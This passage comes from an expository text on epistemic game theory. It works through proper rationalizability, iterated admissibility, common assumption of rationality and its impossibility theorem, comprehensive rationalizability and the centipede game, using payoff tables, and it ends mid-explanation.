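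The only condition permissibility puts on the later levels is that they include everything the first level leaves out. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium of 1978 refined perfect equilibrium by assuming that mistakes more harmful to the player making them are much less likely than less harmful ones. Frank Schuhmacher used the same idea in 1999 to define proper rationalizability, which does not require correct beliefs. Geir Asheim then gave a lexicographic version in *Proper Consistency* (Asheim, 1999) and the published article *Proper rationalizability in lexicographic beliefs* (Asheim, 2002).

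A type *t* respects the opponent's preferences if, for every opponent type *t*′ that it deems possible, *t* deems (*s*, *t*′) infinitely more likely than (*s*′, *t*′) whenever *t*′ prefers strategy *s* to strategy *s*′. A strategy is properly rationalizable if it is optimal for some type that expresses common full belief in caution and in respect for the opponent's preferences.

Respect for preferences implies primary belief in rationality. Suppose the first level of *t* contained a pair (*s*′, *t*′) in which *s*′ was not optimal for *t*′. Then *t*′ would prefer some other strategy *s*, and *t* would have to place (*s*, *t*′) at an earlier level, which is impossible because there is no level before the first. Every properly rationalizable strategy is therefore permissible.

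For two-player games, the concepts are related as follows.

| Condition on beliefs | Players know each other's beliefs | Players may be mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in rationality | Nash equilibrium | Rationalizability |
| Caution and primary belief in rationality | Perfect equilibrium | Permissibility |
| Caution and respect for preferences | Proper equilibrium | Proper rationalizability |

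Blume and colleagues proved the lexicographic characterization of proper equilibrium. Asheim used it to show that every strategy played with positive probability in a proper equilibrium is properly rationalizable. Since every finite game has a proper equilibrium, each player in such a game has a properly rationalizable strategy.

Schuhmacher's original definition instead requires a worse strategy to have at most ε times the probability of a better one, as in the concept that Perea and Roy study, and lets ε shrink to zero. Bob then cannot make M likely by spreading it over fifty types of Ann that all prefer U, because M's total probability is at most ε times U's. Asheim proved that the lexicographic definition selects the same strategies as Schuhmacher's.

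### Respect for preferences in Ann and Bob's game

In this game, requiring respect for preferences does not eliminate any permissible strategy. The lists of expected payoffs computed earlier give each type's full ranking of its own strategies, which we can compare with the opponent's belief.

| Type | Its strategies, best first | Belief of the opponent's type |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | U, M, D | b1: U ≫ M ≫ D |
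| b1 | L, R, C | a1: L ≫ R ≫ C |
| a2 | D, U, M | b2: D ≫ U ≫ M |
| b2 | R, L, C | a2: R ≫ L ≫ C |

The order is the same in every row, so all four types respect the opponent's preferences. U, D, L and R are therefore properly rationalizable.

Respect for preferences does exclude some beliefs. If Bob is certain that Ann has type a1, permissibility lets him believe U ≫ D ≫ M and choose R. Respect for preferences requires him to rank M above D, because a1 prefers M to D, so he must choose L. R remains properly rationalizable only because he may believe that Ann has a different type.

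### Perea's game

Perea (2019), in *Epistemic Game Theory Part 2*, gives a game in which the condition does eliminate a strategy. A reader and Barbara each choose one of three pubs. The reader wants to read without meeting Barbara, who prefers Pub A to Pub B and Pub B to Pub C wherever the reader goes. The reader's payoff is listed first.

| | Barbara in Pub A | Barbara in Pub B | Barbara in Pub C |
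|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader in Pub A** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Reader in Pub B** | 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Reader in Pub C** | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |

Pub A is always Barbara's best choice, so round 1 deletes her other two choices. Pub A then gives the reader 0 and the other pubs give 1, so round 2 deletes that choice. Pubs B and C are both permissible for the reader.

Whether Pub B or Pub C is better for the reader depends on the second level of the reader's belief. If that level assigns probability 1/3 to Barbara choosing Pub B and 2/3 to her choosing Pub C, the expected payoffs by level are (1, 2/3) from Pub B and (1, 1/3) from Pub C, so the reader chooses Pub B. Permissibility allows this belief even though Barbara prefers Pub B to Pub C.

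Every type of Barbara prefers Pub B to Pub C. If the reader's belief respects these preferences, then whenever it includes Pub C with some type, it includes Pub B with that type at an earlier level. Pub B therefore first appears before Pub C, however many types the reader considers. At the level where Pub B first appears, the reader does better in Pub C, which is the only properly rationalizable choice.

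A change to Barbara's payoffs shows why no procedure that only deletes strategies can find the properly rationalizable ones. In Perea's second version, Barbara gets an extra 3 if she can spy on the reader, which requires one of them to be in Pub A and the other in Pub C. Pub A is still always better for her than Pub B, but Pub C now gives her 4 if the reader is in Pub A.

The reader must deem Barbara infinitely more likely to choose Pub A than Pub B, and so prefers Pub B to Pub A. Barbara must then deem the reader infinitely more likely to choose Pub B than Pub A. She is then so unlikely to be able to spy from Pub C that she prefers Pub B to Pub C. The reader must therefore deem her infinitely more likely to choose Pub B than Pub C, and goes to Pub C.

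A procedure that eliminates strategies could delete only Barbara's choice of Pub B at the start. Choosing Pub B gives the reader the maximum payoff of 1 against both of her remaining choices, so no later round could justify deleting it for the reader. This is why the algorithm that Asheim and Perea describe eliminates rankings instead of strategies.

### Are worse mistakes infinitely less likely?

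One reason to accept the condition is that people take more care to avoid serious mistakes. Another is that without it, adding a bad strategy to a game can make a strange choice look reasonable. Blume and colleagues give the following game, which Asheim also uses. The names of the strategies are new.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
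| **High** | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

Without Low, High would weakly dominate Middle for both players, and only High would be permissible. Adding Low makes Middle permissible too, and (Middle, Middle) is even a perfect equilibrium. A player can justify Middle with the belief Middle ≫ Low ≫ High, because Middle is better than High against Low.

But Middle weakly dominates Low, so it is odd to rank Low above High. Under respect for preferences, each player first concludes that the opponent prefers Middle to Low. Against an opponent who is infinitely more likely to play Middle than Low, High is also better than Low. Each player must therefore rank the opponent's High above Low, which makes High better than Middle. Both choose High, as they would if Low did not exist.

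The argument against the condition is that the likelihood of a mistake depends on more than how much it lowers the player's payoff. If Pub C is next door to Pub A, Barbara may walk into it by accident more easily than into Pub B across town. A reader who knows this has a good reason to choose Pub B. The condition also ignores how large the difference in payoffs is. If Barbara's payoff from Pub C were 1.99 instead of 1, the reader would still have to treat her choosing it as infinitely less likely than her choosing Pub B.

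In Ann and Bob's game, the difference can be even smaller. Under his leading hypothesis, Bob's type b1 gets the same payoff from L and R, and he prefers L only because of what happens if Ann plays M. Ann must still deem R infinitely less likely than L.

The resulting rankings can be strange, as in a trading game that Asheim analyses. Two traders trade only if both accept. The first trader would lose 9 from the trade in state a, gain 6 in state b and lose 3 in state c, and the second trader's gains and losses would be the reverse. The three states are equally likely. The first trader learns only whether the state is a, and the second learns only whether it is c.

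In one perfect equilibrium, the first trader always refuses and the second accepts only in state c. If the first trader mistakenly accepts only in state a, she loses nothing, because the second trader refuses in that state, although she would lose 9 if they traded there. If she mistakenly accepts only in the other states, she loses 1 on average, although this could be profitable against some opponents. Respect for preferences therefore requires the second trader to consider the mistake in state a infinitely more likely. He then prefers to accept in every state in the hope of winning 9, so the equilibrium is not proper. In the only proper equilibrium, he accepts in every state with probability 1/5 and only in state c with probability 4/5.

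Asheim and Perea regard surviving the Dekel-Fudenberg procedure as a necessary condition for cautious reasoning, and proper rationalizability as one of several reasonable ways to go further. The pub example supports this view, because the reader cannot rule out Pub B without knowing something about how Barbara makes mistakes, and her payoffs alone do not provide that information.

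## Comparison with iterated admissibility

Iterated admissibility deletes weakly dominated strategies in every round, whereas the Dekel-Fudenberg procedure switches to strict dominance after round 1. In Ann and Bob's game, iterated admissibility deletes M in round 1, L and C in round 2, and U in round 3. This leaves only D and R, while permissibility also allows U and L.

Every strategy that survives iterated admissibility is also permissible. In each round, such a strategy is a best reply to some belief about the opponent's remaining strategies, so it is not strictly dominated. The Dekel-Fudenberg procedure keeps all of those opponent strategies in the same round, and possibly more, so the strategy is a best reply to the same belief under that procedure and is not strictly dominated there either.

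### Whether Bob should consider M or D first

The disagreement starts with L, which Bob can justify with the belief U ≫ M ≫ D but not with U ≫ D ≫ M.

Bob has a good reason not to rank M above D. D is optimal for a cautious Ann who expects R, but M is not optimal for any cautious Ann. If Bob turns out to be wrong about U, it seems sensible for him to consider D first, because a rational Ann could have chosen it.

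There is also a good argument for ranking M above D. If Bob is certain that Ann has type a1 and so expects L, then D is a worse mistake for her than M. Respect for the opponent's preferences therefore requires Bob to rank M above D. This condition compares only the mistakes that Ann could make as type a1, whereas iterated admissibility also considers other types she might have had.

Dale Stahl described iterated admissibility as a condition on how players rank their opponent's strategies. As Asheim and Dufwenberg explain, a player must rank a strategy eliminated in some round below every strategy that survives that round. Permissibility only requires the player to rank it below at least one survivor. Under Stahl's condition, Bob must believe D ≫ U ≫ M, and Ann must rank R first, with L and C after it in any order. The types a2 and b2 have such beliefs.

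### Assumption of rationality

Stahl's condition tells Bob how to rank Ann's strategies but not what he thinks about her reasoning. Brandenburger and colleagues supplied this with a stronger kind of belief, which they call assumption. For a finite model and a full-support belief whose levels don't overlap, a player assumes an event *E* if there is a level *j* such that

- every level up to *j* gives *E* probability one;
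- every level after *j* gives *E* probability zero.

Because the belief has full support, every possibility in *E* then comes before every possibility outside *E*. Primary belief in *E* only requires the first level to give *E* probability one, so some possibilities in *E* can come after possibilities outside *E*.

In terms of preferences, this means that if Bob strictly prefers one option to another given *E*, he also strictly prefers it overall. This is the stronger sense of "infinitely more likely" introduced earlier.

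They call a strategy-type pair rational if the strategy is optimal for the type and the type has full support over all the opponent's strategy-type pairs in the model. The requirements for Bob to assume that Ann is rational therefore depend on which types the model contains. In the smallest model, with only a1 and b1, the only rational pair for Ann is (U, a1). Bob's type b1 puts this pair first, so he assumes that she is rational, and he can rank M above D.

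Adding a type a6 for Ann, with the belief (R, b1) ≫ (L, b1) ≫ (C, b1), creates a second rational pair, (D, a6), because D is optimal for a6. Bob's belief must now cover six pairs, and if he assumes that Ann is rational, (U, a1) and (D, a6) must come before the other four. D therefore comes before M, and Bob chooses R however he ranks the two rational pairs. No further type could undo this by making M rational, since M is inadmissible.

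Suppose b1 has the belief (D, a6) ≫ (U, a1), with the other four pairs together at a third level. Then R is Bob's only optimal strategy. Ann's type a6 assumes that Bob is rational because it puts (R, b1) first, while type a1 does not because it puts (L, b1) first. Bob assumes that Ann is rational. He also assumes that she is rational and assumes his rationality, an event that contains only (D, a6). All higher orders also hold, and the players choose D and R.

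### Why assumption is not monotone

Enlarging the model to include an Ann who plays D ruled out L for Bob. This can happen because assumption is not monotone. For example, the belief U ≫ M ≫ D assumes that Ann plays U, but not that she plays U or D. L could not be ruled out this way under permissibility, because a type that supports a strategy in the smaller model still supports it in the larger one.

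This looks like a defect, since anyone sure of U should be at least as sure of "U or D". Brandenburger and colleagues defend it by interpreting assuming an event as being willing to decide on the basis of that event alone. Bob is willing to decide on the basis of U whenever his choices give different payoffs there. To take D into account as well, he has to go down to his third level, and before that he has to consider M, which may affect his choice.

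Because assumption is not monotone, Ann might assume that Bob is rational and assumes her rationality, without assuming that he is rational. Brandenburger and colleagues therefore require each order of assumption separately. Ann must be rational, assume that Bob is rational, assume that he is rational and assumes her rationality, and so on. Rationality and common assumption of rationality holds when both players meet all of these conditions.

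### Self-admissible sets

The first of their three main theorems describes what common assumption of rationality implies in an arbitrary model. The strategies that it allows form a self-admissible set, which consists of a set of strategies for each player such that

- every strategy in it is admissible in the original game;
- no mixture of a player's original strategies weakly dominates any of that player's strategies in the set, when the opponent is limited to the set;
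- if a mixture has exactly the same payoffs as a strategy in the set, the set also contains every pure strategy in that mixture.

Conversely, every self-admissible set is the set of strategies that common assumption of rationality allows in some model. The second condition uses weak dominance where the definition of a weak best-response set uses strict dominance. The third is necessary because a type that finds a strategy optimal must also find every strategy used in an equivalent mixture optimal. Those strategies are therefore rational too, so an opponent who assumes rationality has to consider them before any irrational choice.

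Ann and Bob's game has three nonempty self-admissible sets: U with L, U with both L and R, and D with R. The four permissible strategies together do not form a self-admissible set, because R weakly dominates L when Ann is limited to U and D.

Both U and L are admissible in the original table. U gives Ann her highest possible payoff against L, which is 2, and L gives Bob his highest possible payoff against U, which is 1. No mixture of other strategies has the same payoffs as either. U with L is therefore self-admissible, although iterated admissibility deletes both strategies. This cannot happen with strict dominance, where every best-response set lies inside the set of strategies that survive repeated deletion.

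The smallest model, with a1 and b1, produces exactly this set. It suits players whose shared history makes them ignore any Ann who expects R. If no Ann expects R, D is a mistake like any other, and Bob has no reason to consider it before M.

### What happens when the model leaves nothing out

Iterated admissibility requires a model in which Bob cannot overlook any rational Ann. Brandenburger and colleagues call a model complete if it has a type for every full-support belief with non-overlapping levels, and at least one type without full support. They prove in their second theorem that in a complete model, the strategies consistent with rationality and *m*th-order assumption of rationality are exactly those that survive *m* + 1 rounds of iterated admissibility. Ann's choice of D over U takes three rounds, so it requires second-order assumption.

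The proof shows why the rounds use weak dominance. Suppose Ann assumes an event in which Bob uses exactly the strategies that survived the previous round. The levels up to *j* then cover all those strategies and no others. Collapsing these levels into one distribution, as before, gives every survivor positive probability, so no strategy weakly dominates Ann's optimal strategy when Bob is restricted to the survivors. Under primary belief, the first level may leave out some survivors, so the same argument rules out only strict dominance.

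The types without full support are also needed to justify some strategies. In the earlier game, Ann's payoffs against Left, Centre and Right are (4, 4, 0) from Top, (0, 0, 4) from Middle and (3, 2, 2) from Bottom, while Bob gets 0 from Left and 1 from Centre or Right. Iterated admissibility deletes only Left, so Bottom survives. To justify Bottom, Ann's first level must make Centre and Right equally likely, and the level that breaks the tie must include both Left and Right. Left is never rational, so if Ann assumes that Bob is rational, Right must also be irrational for the type of Bob it is paired with at that later level. But Right is always optimal for Bob, so it can be irrational only if that type lacks full support.

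Ann must therefore consider it possible that Bob is not cautious. Brandenburger and colleagues think this is right, since a player who considers everything possible should also consider possible an opponent who doesn't. Permissibility, as defined through common full belief, instead requires Ann to be certain at every level that Bob is cautious.

### The impossibility theorem

The second theorem covers each finite order of assumption separately. The third theorem concerns common assumption of rationality, which requires all orders at once. If a complete model is also continuous, meaning that neighbouring types have neighbouring beliefs, then no strategy-type pair in it satisfies this condition unless the players are indifferent between all their strategies.

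The reason is that players run out of levels. Let *E*₁ be the event that Bob is rational, *E*₂ the event that he also assumes Ann's rationality, and so on. In a complete continuous model, each event is significantly smaller than the one before. If Ann assumes both *E*₁ and *E*₂, she must place the pairs that belong only to *E*₁ after those in *E*₂ and before those outside *E*₁. Each further event she assumes takes up another level. With five levels, she can assume *E*₁ to *E*₄, with *E*₄ at the first level, but to assume *E*₅ as well she would need another level before that one.

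Adding levels to a belief only postpones the problem, because every belief in the theory has finitely many levels. Brandenburger and colleagues suspected that infinite sequences with a first level would not help either. Small models can avoid the problem because their events need not shrink. In the model with a1 and b1, the same pairs satisfy every order.

The theorem does not affect the prediction for any particular finite game, since deletion stops after finitely many rounds and finitely many orders are enough. But the number of orders depends on the game, so no single condition on beliefs yields iterated admissibility in all games. Permissibility avoids this problem because one first level can satisfy every order of primary belief.

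### Replies to the impossibility theorem

Dekel and colleagues removed the ban on overlapping levels and found that all three theorems remain true, including the impossibility, so the ban does not cause the problem. They first had to revise the definition of assumption. Suppose Bob gives U and D probability 1/2 each at the first level, is certain of M at the second and is certain of D at the third. Given that Ann plays U or D, he prefers a bet that pays 1 on D to one that pays 1 on U. If the bet on U also pays 1 on M, he prefers it overall, because his second level decides before his third. So he does not assume "U or D", although his first level covers it completely. Under the revised definition, later levels may include the event again, but they may not add new information about how its parts compare.

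Keisler and Lee (2023), in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, kept the original definition and dropped continuity. They proved that for every finite game, some complete but discontinuous model allows common assumption of rationality, and that in any complete model that allows it, the players choose exactly the iteratively admissible strategies. In such a model the events *E*₁, *E*₂, … may keep shrinking, but from some point on the shrinking no longer matters for assumption, so infinitely many of them can share a level.

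In an infinite model, a player who assumes an event must consider every part of it that an open set picks out, so the more sets of types count as open, the more cautious the player must be. Keisler and Lee show that two complete models can contain the same types with the same beliefs of every order, while only one of them allows common assumption of rationality. The impossibility in the other model therefore does not come from having too many beliefs. But the solution relies on the analyst's notion of closeness between types, and critics had already objected to full support because it depends on that notion. The open sets also have to suit the game, and Keisler and Lee do not settle whether one model could work for all games with the same strategies.

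Catonini and De Vito avoid the topology by requiring caution only about strategies. They replace assumption with cautious belief, under which a player considers every strategy in an event before anything outside it. If Bob cautiously believes that Ann is rational and cautious, and the model contains both kinds of Ann, he must consider U and D before M. There are finitely many strategies, so he needs only finitely many levels. Common cautious belief is possible in a universal model, even though that model is continuous, and there it allows exactly the iteratively admissible strategies. In arbitrary models, it again gives the self-admissible sets.

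Catonini and De Vito's theory also lets everyone be certain that everyone is cautious. Once Ann has considered Centre and Right, a later level of her beliefs may include both Left and Right, with Right played by a cautious and rational Bob, so she can justify Bottom without doubting his caution. One limitation is that, for any nontrivial game, there is a complete model in which their conditions do not give iterated admissibility. Catonini and De Vito show this much as Friedenberg and Keisler did for repeated strict deletion.

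De Vito has since used infinitesimal probabilities to give a round-by-round definition that resembles Brandenburger's definition of permissibility. A strategy survives a round if it is optimal under some belief in which the player cautiously believes every earlier set of the opponent's surviving strategies. The condition has to include every earlier set, not just the latest, because cautious belief is not monotone either. For simultaneous games, the definition is a version of Stahl's condition.

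Small models are enough if players must consider possible everything that their trust in the opponent does not rule out. Halpern and Pass (2019), in *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, express this requirement with an operator that means "all the player knows". In their theory, a player also has fallback beliefs. All Bob knows is that Ann reasons to a certain depth. If that is wrong, all he knows is that she reasons one step less deeply, and so on until he knows nothing about her.

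Halpern and Pass also give a version with ordinary probabilities. We can illustrate it by letting Bob give D probability 1 − *e* − *e*², U probability *e* and M probability *e*². His doubts are as small as those in the previous section, but they support only R because each kind of doubt is much smaller than the one before it.

### Comprehensive rationalizability

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2019), in *Comprehensive Rationalizability*, took the opposite approach, starting from conditions on beliefs that they found sensible and accepting whatever strategies resulted. Their players do not rule out any opponent strategy, and the levels of their beliefs about strategies do not overlap. If a rational opponent could play a strategy, the players attribute it only to rational opponents. Heifetz and colleagues compare this to finding the typescript of an unknown Dostoyevsky novel and giving not even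 an infinitesimal chance to a monkey having typed it.

The resulting concept, comprehensive rationalizability, always selects permissible strategies, but it neither contains iterated admissibility nor is contained in it. One example keeps Ann's payoffs from Top, Middle and Bottom but changes Bob's. Left still gives him 0. Centre gives him 1 against Top and Middle and 2 against Bottom, while Right gives him 2 against Top and Middle and 1 against Bottom.

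Iterated admissibility deletes Left and then stops. Under comprehensive rationalizability, Bottom can be as good for Ann as Top and Middle only if Centre and Right are equally likely at her first level. Since both strategies are already in that level, the next contains only Left, against which Top is better than Bottom, so Bottom is eliminated. Right is then better for Bob than Centre, and Middle is Ann's best reply to Right, so only Middle and Right remain.

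In another example, Ann has a fourth strategy, which gives her 5 against Left and 0 otherwise. Left still gives Bob 0. Right gives him 2 against the new strategy and 1 against the other three, while Centre gives him 2 against Bottom and 1 against the other three. After deleting Left, iterated admissibility deletes the new strategy, then Right, then Middle and Bottom, which leaves Top and Centre. Comprehensive rationalizability rejects Bottom and the new strategy in the same round, so Bob has no reason to consider one before the other. Since Centre is better against Bottom and Right is better against the new strategy, Centre and Right both survive, as do Top and Middle.

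Comprehensive rationalizability and iterated admissibility agree whenever one player has only two strategies, and in many economic applications. In Ann and Bob's game, both leave D and R.

### Proper rationalizability can be stronger or weaker

Proper rationalizability and iterated admissibility both strengthen permissibility, but neither implies the other. The table compares them in Ann and Bob's game and in Perea's first pub game, where the reader wants to avoid Barbara.

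| Player | Permissible | Iteratively admissible | Properly rationalizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | U, D | D | U, D |
| Bob | L, R | R | L, R |
| Reader | Pub B, Pub C | Pub B, Pub C | Pub C |
| Barbara | Pub A | Pub A | Pub A |

In the pub game, iterated admissibility deletes the same strategies as the Dekel-Fudenberg procedure. It does not use Barbara's preference for Pub B over Pub C, which leads the reader to choose Pub C under proper rationalizability.

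### Are the sharper predictions worth it?

A voting example that Heifetz and colleagues take from Hervé Moulin shows what iterated admissibility can achieve. A president and two other voters choose among *a*, *b* and *c*. The option with a majority wins, and if all three vote differently, the president's choice wins. From best to worst, the president ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c*, the second voter *c*, *a*, *b*, and the third voter *b*, *c*, *a*.

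Round 1 leaves the president with only *a*, the second voter with *a* or *c*, and the third with *b* or *c*. Since the president votes for *a*, each of the others can only gain by voting for *c*. Iterated admissibility therefore predicts that *c* wins, the president's worst outcome.

The Dekel-Fudenberg procedure stops after round 1, because *c* only weakly dominates the alternatives. The second voter may still vote for *a*, but permissibility seems too weak here, because the belief that justifies this vote is strange. At the first level, the president votes for *a* and the third voter for *b*, so the second voter's choice makes no difference. At the next level, the president votes for *b* and the third voter for *a*, both of which are weakly dominated. The second voter thus considers two foolish votes before the possibility that the third voter sensibly votes for *c*.

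One drawback of using weak dominance in every round is that the result can depend on the order of deletion, as described earlier. The order can even change the players' payoffs, as in the following game, where Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If we delete only Top first, Right weakly dominates Left, and the payoffs are (2, 1). If we delete only Bottom first, Left weakly dominates Right, and the payoffs are (1, 1). Deleting both at once leaves the column player indifferent, so either outcome is possible. The usual rule of deleting all inadmissible strategies at once has a justification, since a player who assumes rationality has to treat them all as irrational from the start. In Ann and Bob's game, every order of deletion leads to D and R.

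A deeper worry is that the timing of deletion enters the players' beliefs even under the usual rule. Asheim and Dufwenberg illustrate it with this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Middle** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Iterated admissibility deletes Bottom, then Right, then Middle. To reject Right, the column player must consider Middle before Bottom. But the procedure then deletes Middle too, and the only reason to treat Middle as more sensible than Bottom is that it was deleted later. Asheim and Dufwenberg call this inference questionable at best, and for this game they prefer the Dekel-Fudenberg procedure, which deletes only Bottom.

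They reach the opposite verdict if Middle always gives the row player a payoff of 1 and Bottom always gives 0. Top and Middle are equally good whatever the column player does, and Bottom is always worse. The column player should surely consider Middle before Bottom and choose Left, as iterated admissibility requires. Permissibility still allows Right, but respect for preferences would also exclude it, so this case does not favour iterated admissibility over proper rationalizability.

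Asheim and Dufwenberg's own solution eliminates sets of strategies instead of single strategies. Each player thinks about which set of strategies the opponent might regard as reasonable, and considers everything in that set before anything outside it. They call the surviving sets fully permissible. With the payoffs in the table, the column player's fully permissible sets are Left alone and both columns together. With the changed payoffs, the only one is Left alone.

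For Ann and Bob, this procedure leaves only D and R. Bob could consider L reasonable only if he thought U was Ann's only reasonable choice. Ann would reject D only if she thought R was unlikely to be among Bob's reasonable choices. But R is reasonable for Bob whether he thinks Ann's reasonable choices are U, D or both, so Ann has to take R seriously, which makes D reasonable for her. This argument against L does not depend on which strategy was eliminated first.

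The prediction of D and R depends on Bob being willing to consider an Ann who expects R. If long experience has convinced him that she expects L, then D is her worst mistake, and he can sensibly prepare for M instead. An arbitrarily small chance that the opponent has other payoffs is also enough to bring back U and L, whereas the set of permissible strategies is robust to such a change.

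## Permissible strategies in games with successive moves

When players move in turn, Bob may find out before he chooses that the first level of his belief about Ann was wrong. His choice then depends on the later levels, which permissibility restricts very little.

Schulte (2003), in *Iterated Backward Inference*, uses a three-move version of the centipede game:

1. Ann stops, which gives her 1 and Bob 0, or continues.
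2. Bob stops, which gives Ann 0 and him 2, or continues.
3. Ann stops, which gives her 3 and Bob 1, or continues, which gives her 2 and Bob 4.

This is a game of perfect information, because the players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Backward induction, the usual way to solve such a game, starts with the last move and works back to the first, taking the later choices as given. At her second move, Ann gets 2 if she continues and 3 if she stops, so she stops. Bob therefore gets 1 if he continues and 2 if he stops, so he stops. Ann then gets 0 if she continues and 1 if she stops, so she stops at her first move.

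### The game as a table

A strategy in a game with successive moves is a plan that covers every move a player might have to make. If Ann plans to stop at once, the rest of her plan doesn't affect the outcome, so one row of the payoff table can represent all such plans.

| | Bob stops | Bob continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop at once** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Continue, then stop** | 0, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Continue twice** | 0, 2 | 2, 4 |

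Round 1 of the Dekel-Fudenberg procedure deletes Ann's strategy "continue twice", which is weakly dominated by "continue, then stop". In the smaller table, stopping is better for Bob than continuing if Ann continues, but both give him 0 if she stops at once. Stopping therefore dominates continuing only weakly, so the procedure ends. Ann may stop at once or continue and then stop, and Bob may stop or continue.

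Permissibility thus excludes only the outcome in which both players always continue. Iterated admissibility would next delete Bob's strategy of continuing and then Ann's, leaving the backward induction outcome.

### The belief that supports continuing

Bob's choice matters only if Ann continues, so he has to consider what she would do next. If he thinks she would continue again with probability *q*, he expects 1 + 3*q* from continuing and 2 from stopping, so he should continue if *q* is above 1/3.

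In *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022) give a belief with this effect, in a game that differs from Schulte's only by constants that don't affect any choice. At the first level, Bob is certain that Ann stops at once. At the second, he gives each of her three plans probability 1/3. After seeing her continue, he discards the first level and uses the second, under which she is equally likely to stop or continue at her next move, so he expects 2.5 from continuing.

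A model with four types shows that this belief is compatible with everything permissibility requires. The type bC holds the belief just described.

| Type | Belief | Expected payoffs by level | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| aS | (stop, bS) ≫ (continue, bS) | stop at once (1, 1), continue then stop (0, 3), continue twice (0, 2) | stop at once |
| aC | (continue, bC) ≫ (stop, bC) | stop at once (1, 1), continue then stop (3, 0), continue twice (2, 0) | continue, then stop |
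| bS | (stop at once, aS) ≫ (continue then stop, aS) ≫ (continue twice, aS) | stop (0, 2, 2), continue (0, 1, 4) | stop |
| bC | (stop at once, aS), then 1/3 on each plan with aS | stop (0, 4/3), continue (0, 5/3) | continue |

All four types are cautious, and the first level of each type's belief pairs an opponent's type with a strategy that is optimal for it. The types deem only one another possible, so they express common full belief in both properties.

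If Ann has type aC and Bob has type bC, Ann continues, Bob continues, and Ann then stops. Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1, which is better for both than the backward induction outcome. Bob believes Ann should have stopped at her first move, so he takes her continuing for a mistake and thinks she may well make another. In fact she made no mistake, because she correctly predicted how he would react.

Primary belief in rationality allows Bob's reaction, because it restricts only the first level of his belief, and Ann's first move contradicts that whole level. Continuing twice is never rational for Ann if she is cautious, but Bob need not consider a rational reason for her move before an irrational one.

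Bob can permissibly plan to continue only if he is certain, at the first level, that Ann will not continue, so he expects never to carry out the plan. Suppose his first level instead gave some positive probability *p* to Ann's continuing. Since he primarily believes that she is rational, all of *p* would have to go to "continue, then stop". He would then expect 2*p* from stopping and *p* from continuing, so he would stop.

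Respect for the opponent's preferences would rule out Bob's belief. Every cautious type of Ann prefers "continue, then stop" to "continue twice", so Bob would have to rank them in that order and stop. Schulte turns this idea into an elimination procedure that works through the game tree. The procedure gives the backward induction solution in this game, but when applied to the payoff table alone, it deletes only what the Dekel-Fudenberg procedure deletes.

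### Certainty of rationality at the start

The three-move game is an instance of a general theorem from Ben-Porath's (1997) *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backwards Induction in Perfect-Information Games*. The theorem covers perfect-information games where no player gets the same payoff from two different endings. If, when such a game begins, each player is certain (gives probability one) that all are rational, certain that the others are certain of this, and so on, then the possible outcomes are exactly those that survive the Dekel-Fudenberg procedure.

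His players have ordinary probabilities, which they revise when something unexpected happens, and he does not assume caution. He gets the round of weak deletion from a stricter definition of rationality, which requires a plan to be optimal at every point of the game given what the player would believe there. Ann's plan to continue twice does not meet this definition, even if she is certain at the start that Bob will never let her reach her second move, because continuing there would mean giving up a payoff.

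With only two moves, the theorem gives the backward induction outcome, because the second player chooses rationally and the first player is certain of this when choosing. This argument does not extend to three moves, because Bob then has to judge Ann after seeing her do something he had ruled out.

In the working-paper version, Ben-Porath (1992) describes several theories that a surprised player might form, using a four-move game in which Bob also has the last move:

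- Ann is irrational and is as likely to continue as to stop at her next move.
- Ann is rational but thinks that Bob is irrational and may continue at the very end.
- Ann is rational and thinks Bob is too, but expects him to adopt the first theory.

Bob should continue if he holds either of the first two theories and stop if he holds the third, because then Ann is only bluffing. In each theory, someone is irrational or is thought to be. Ben-Porath credits Philip Reny with proving that this is unavoidable. In the three-move game, if common certainty of rationality still held at Bob's move, he would expect Ann to stop next and would stop himself. Ann would have foreseen this, so it would have been irrational for her to continue. Common certainty of rationality can therefore hold at the start of a game and fail later.

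The theorem also allows an incumbent firm to fight early competitors in Selten's chain-store game, in the hope of deterring later ones. Backward induction excludes this because fighting the last competitor is never profitable, so fighting the one before it cannot deter anyone.

Ben-Porath also looked for further assumptions that would rule out such behaviour. In centipede games of any length, Ann stops at once if there is also common certainty that each player gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy and beliefs. If she continued, Bob would not be surprised, so he would still believe she is rational and would stop. For perfect-information games in general, there must also be common certainty about which possibilities each player takes seriously. Play then follows the path of some Nash equilibrium, though not always the one that backward induction selects.

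### Does one mistake make another more likely?

Ben-Porath obtains backward induction by adding mistakes. Players may fail to carry out the move they intended. They have common certainty that every such slip is possible but that, at any point in the game, each later slip has a small probability. Bob can then explain Ann's first move as a slip and still expect her to stop at her next move. In the three-move game, any probability below 1/3 is small enough.

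Permissibility also allows Bob to explain Ann's move as a mistake, but it does not require him to think a second mistake unlikely. The disagreement in the three-move game is only on this point. If Ann pressed the wrong button, Bob has little reason to expect her to do it again. But if she misunderstood the rules or was not paying attention, a second mistake is quite likely.

Asheim and Brunnschweiler test the role of this inference by giving Ann's second move to a third player, Carol, who has the same payoffs as Ann. A mistake by Ann is now weak evidence about what Carol will do. But the Dekel-Fudenberg procedure still lets Bob continue, because it allows him to believe that Ann's and Carol's mistakes are correlated. His first-level belief can be that Ann stops and Carol would stop, and his second-level belief can divide probability equally among the other three combinations. If Ann continues,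 he then assigns probability 1/2 to Carol continuing.

They therefore propose a version in which players must treat different opponents as independent at all levels of their beliefs. To make this precise, they use infinitesimals. Bob's lexicographic belief must be equivalent to a single distribution, with infinitesimal probabilities, that one can obtain by multiplying a separate distribution for Ann by one for Carol. The elimination then runs as follows:

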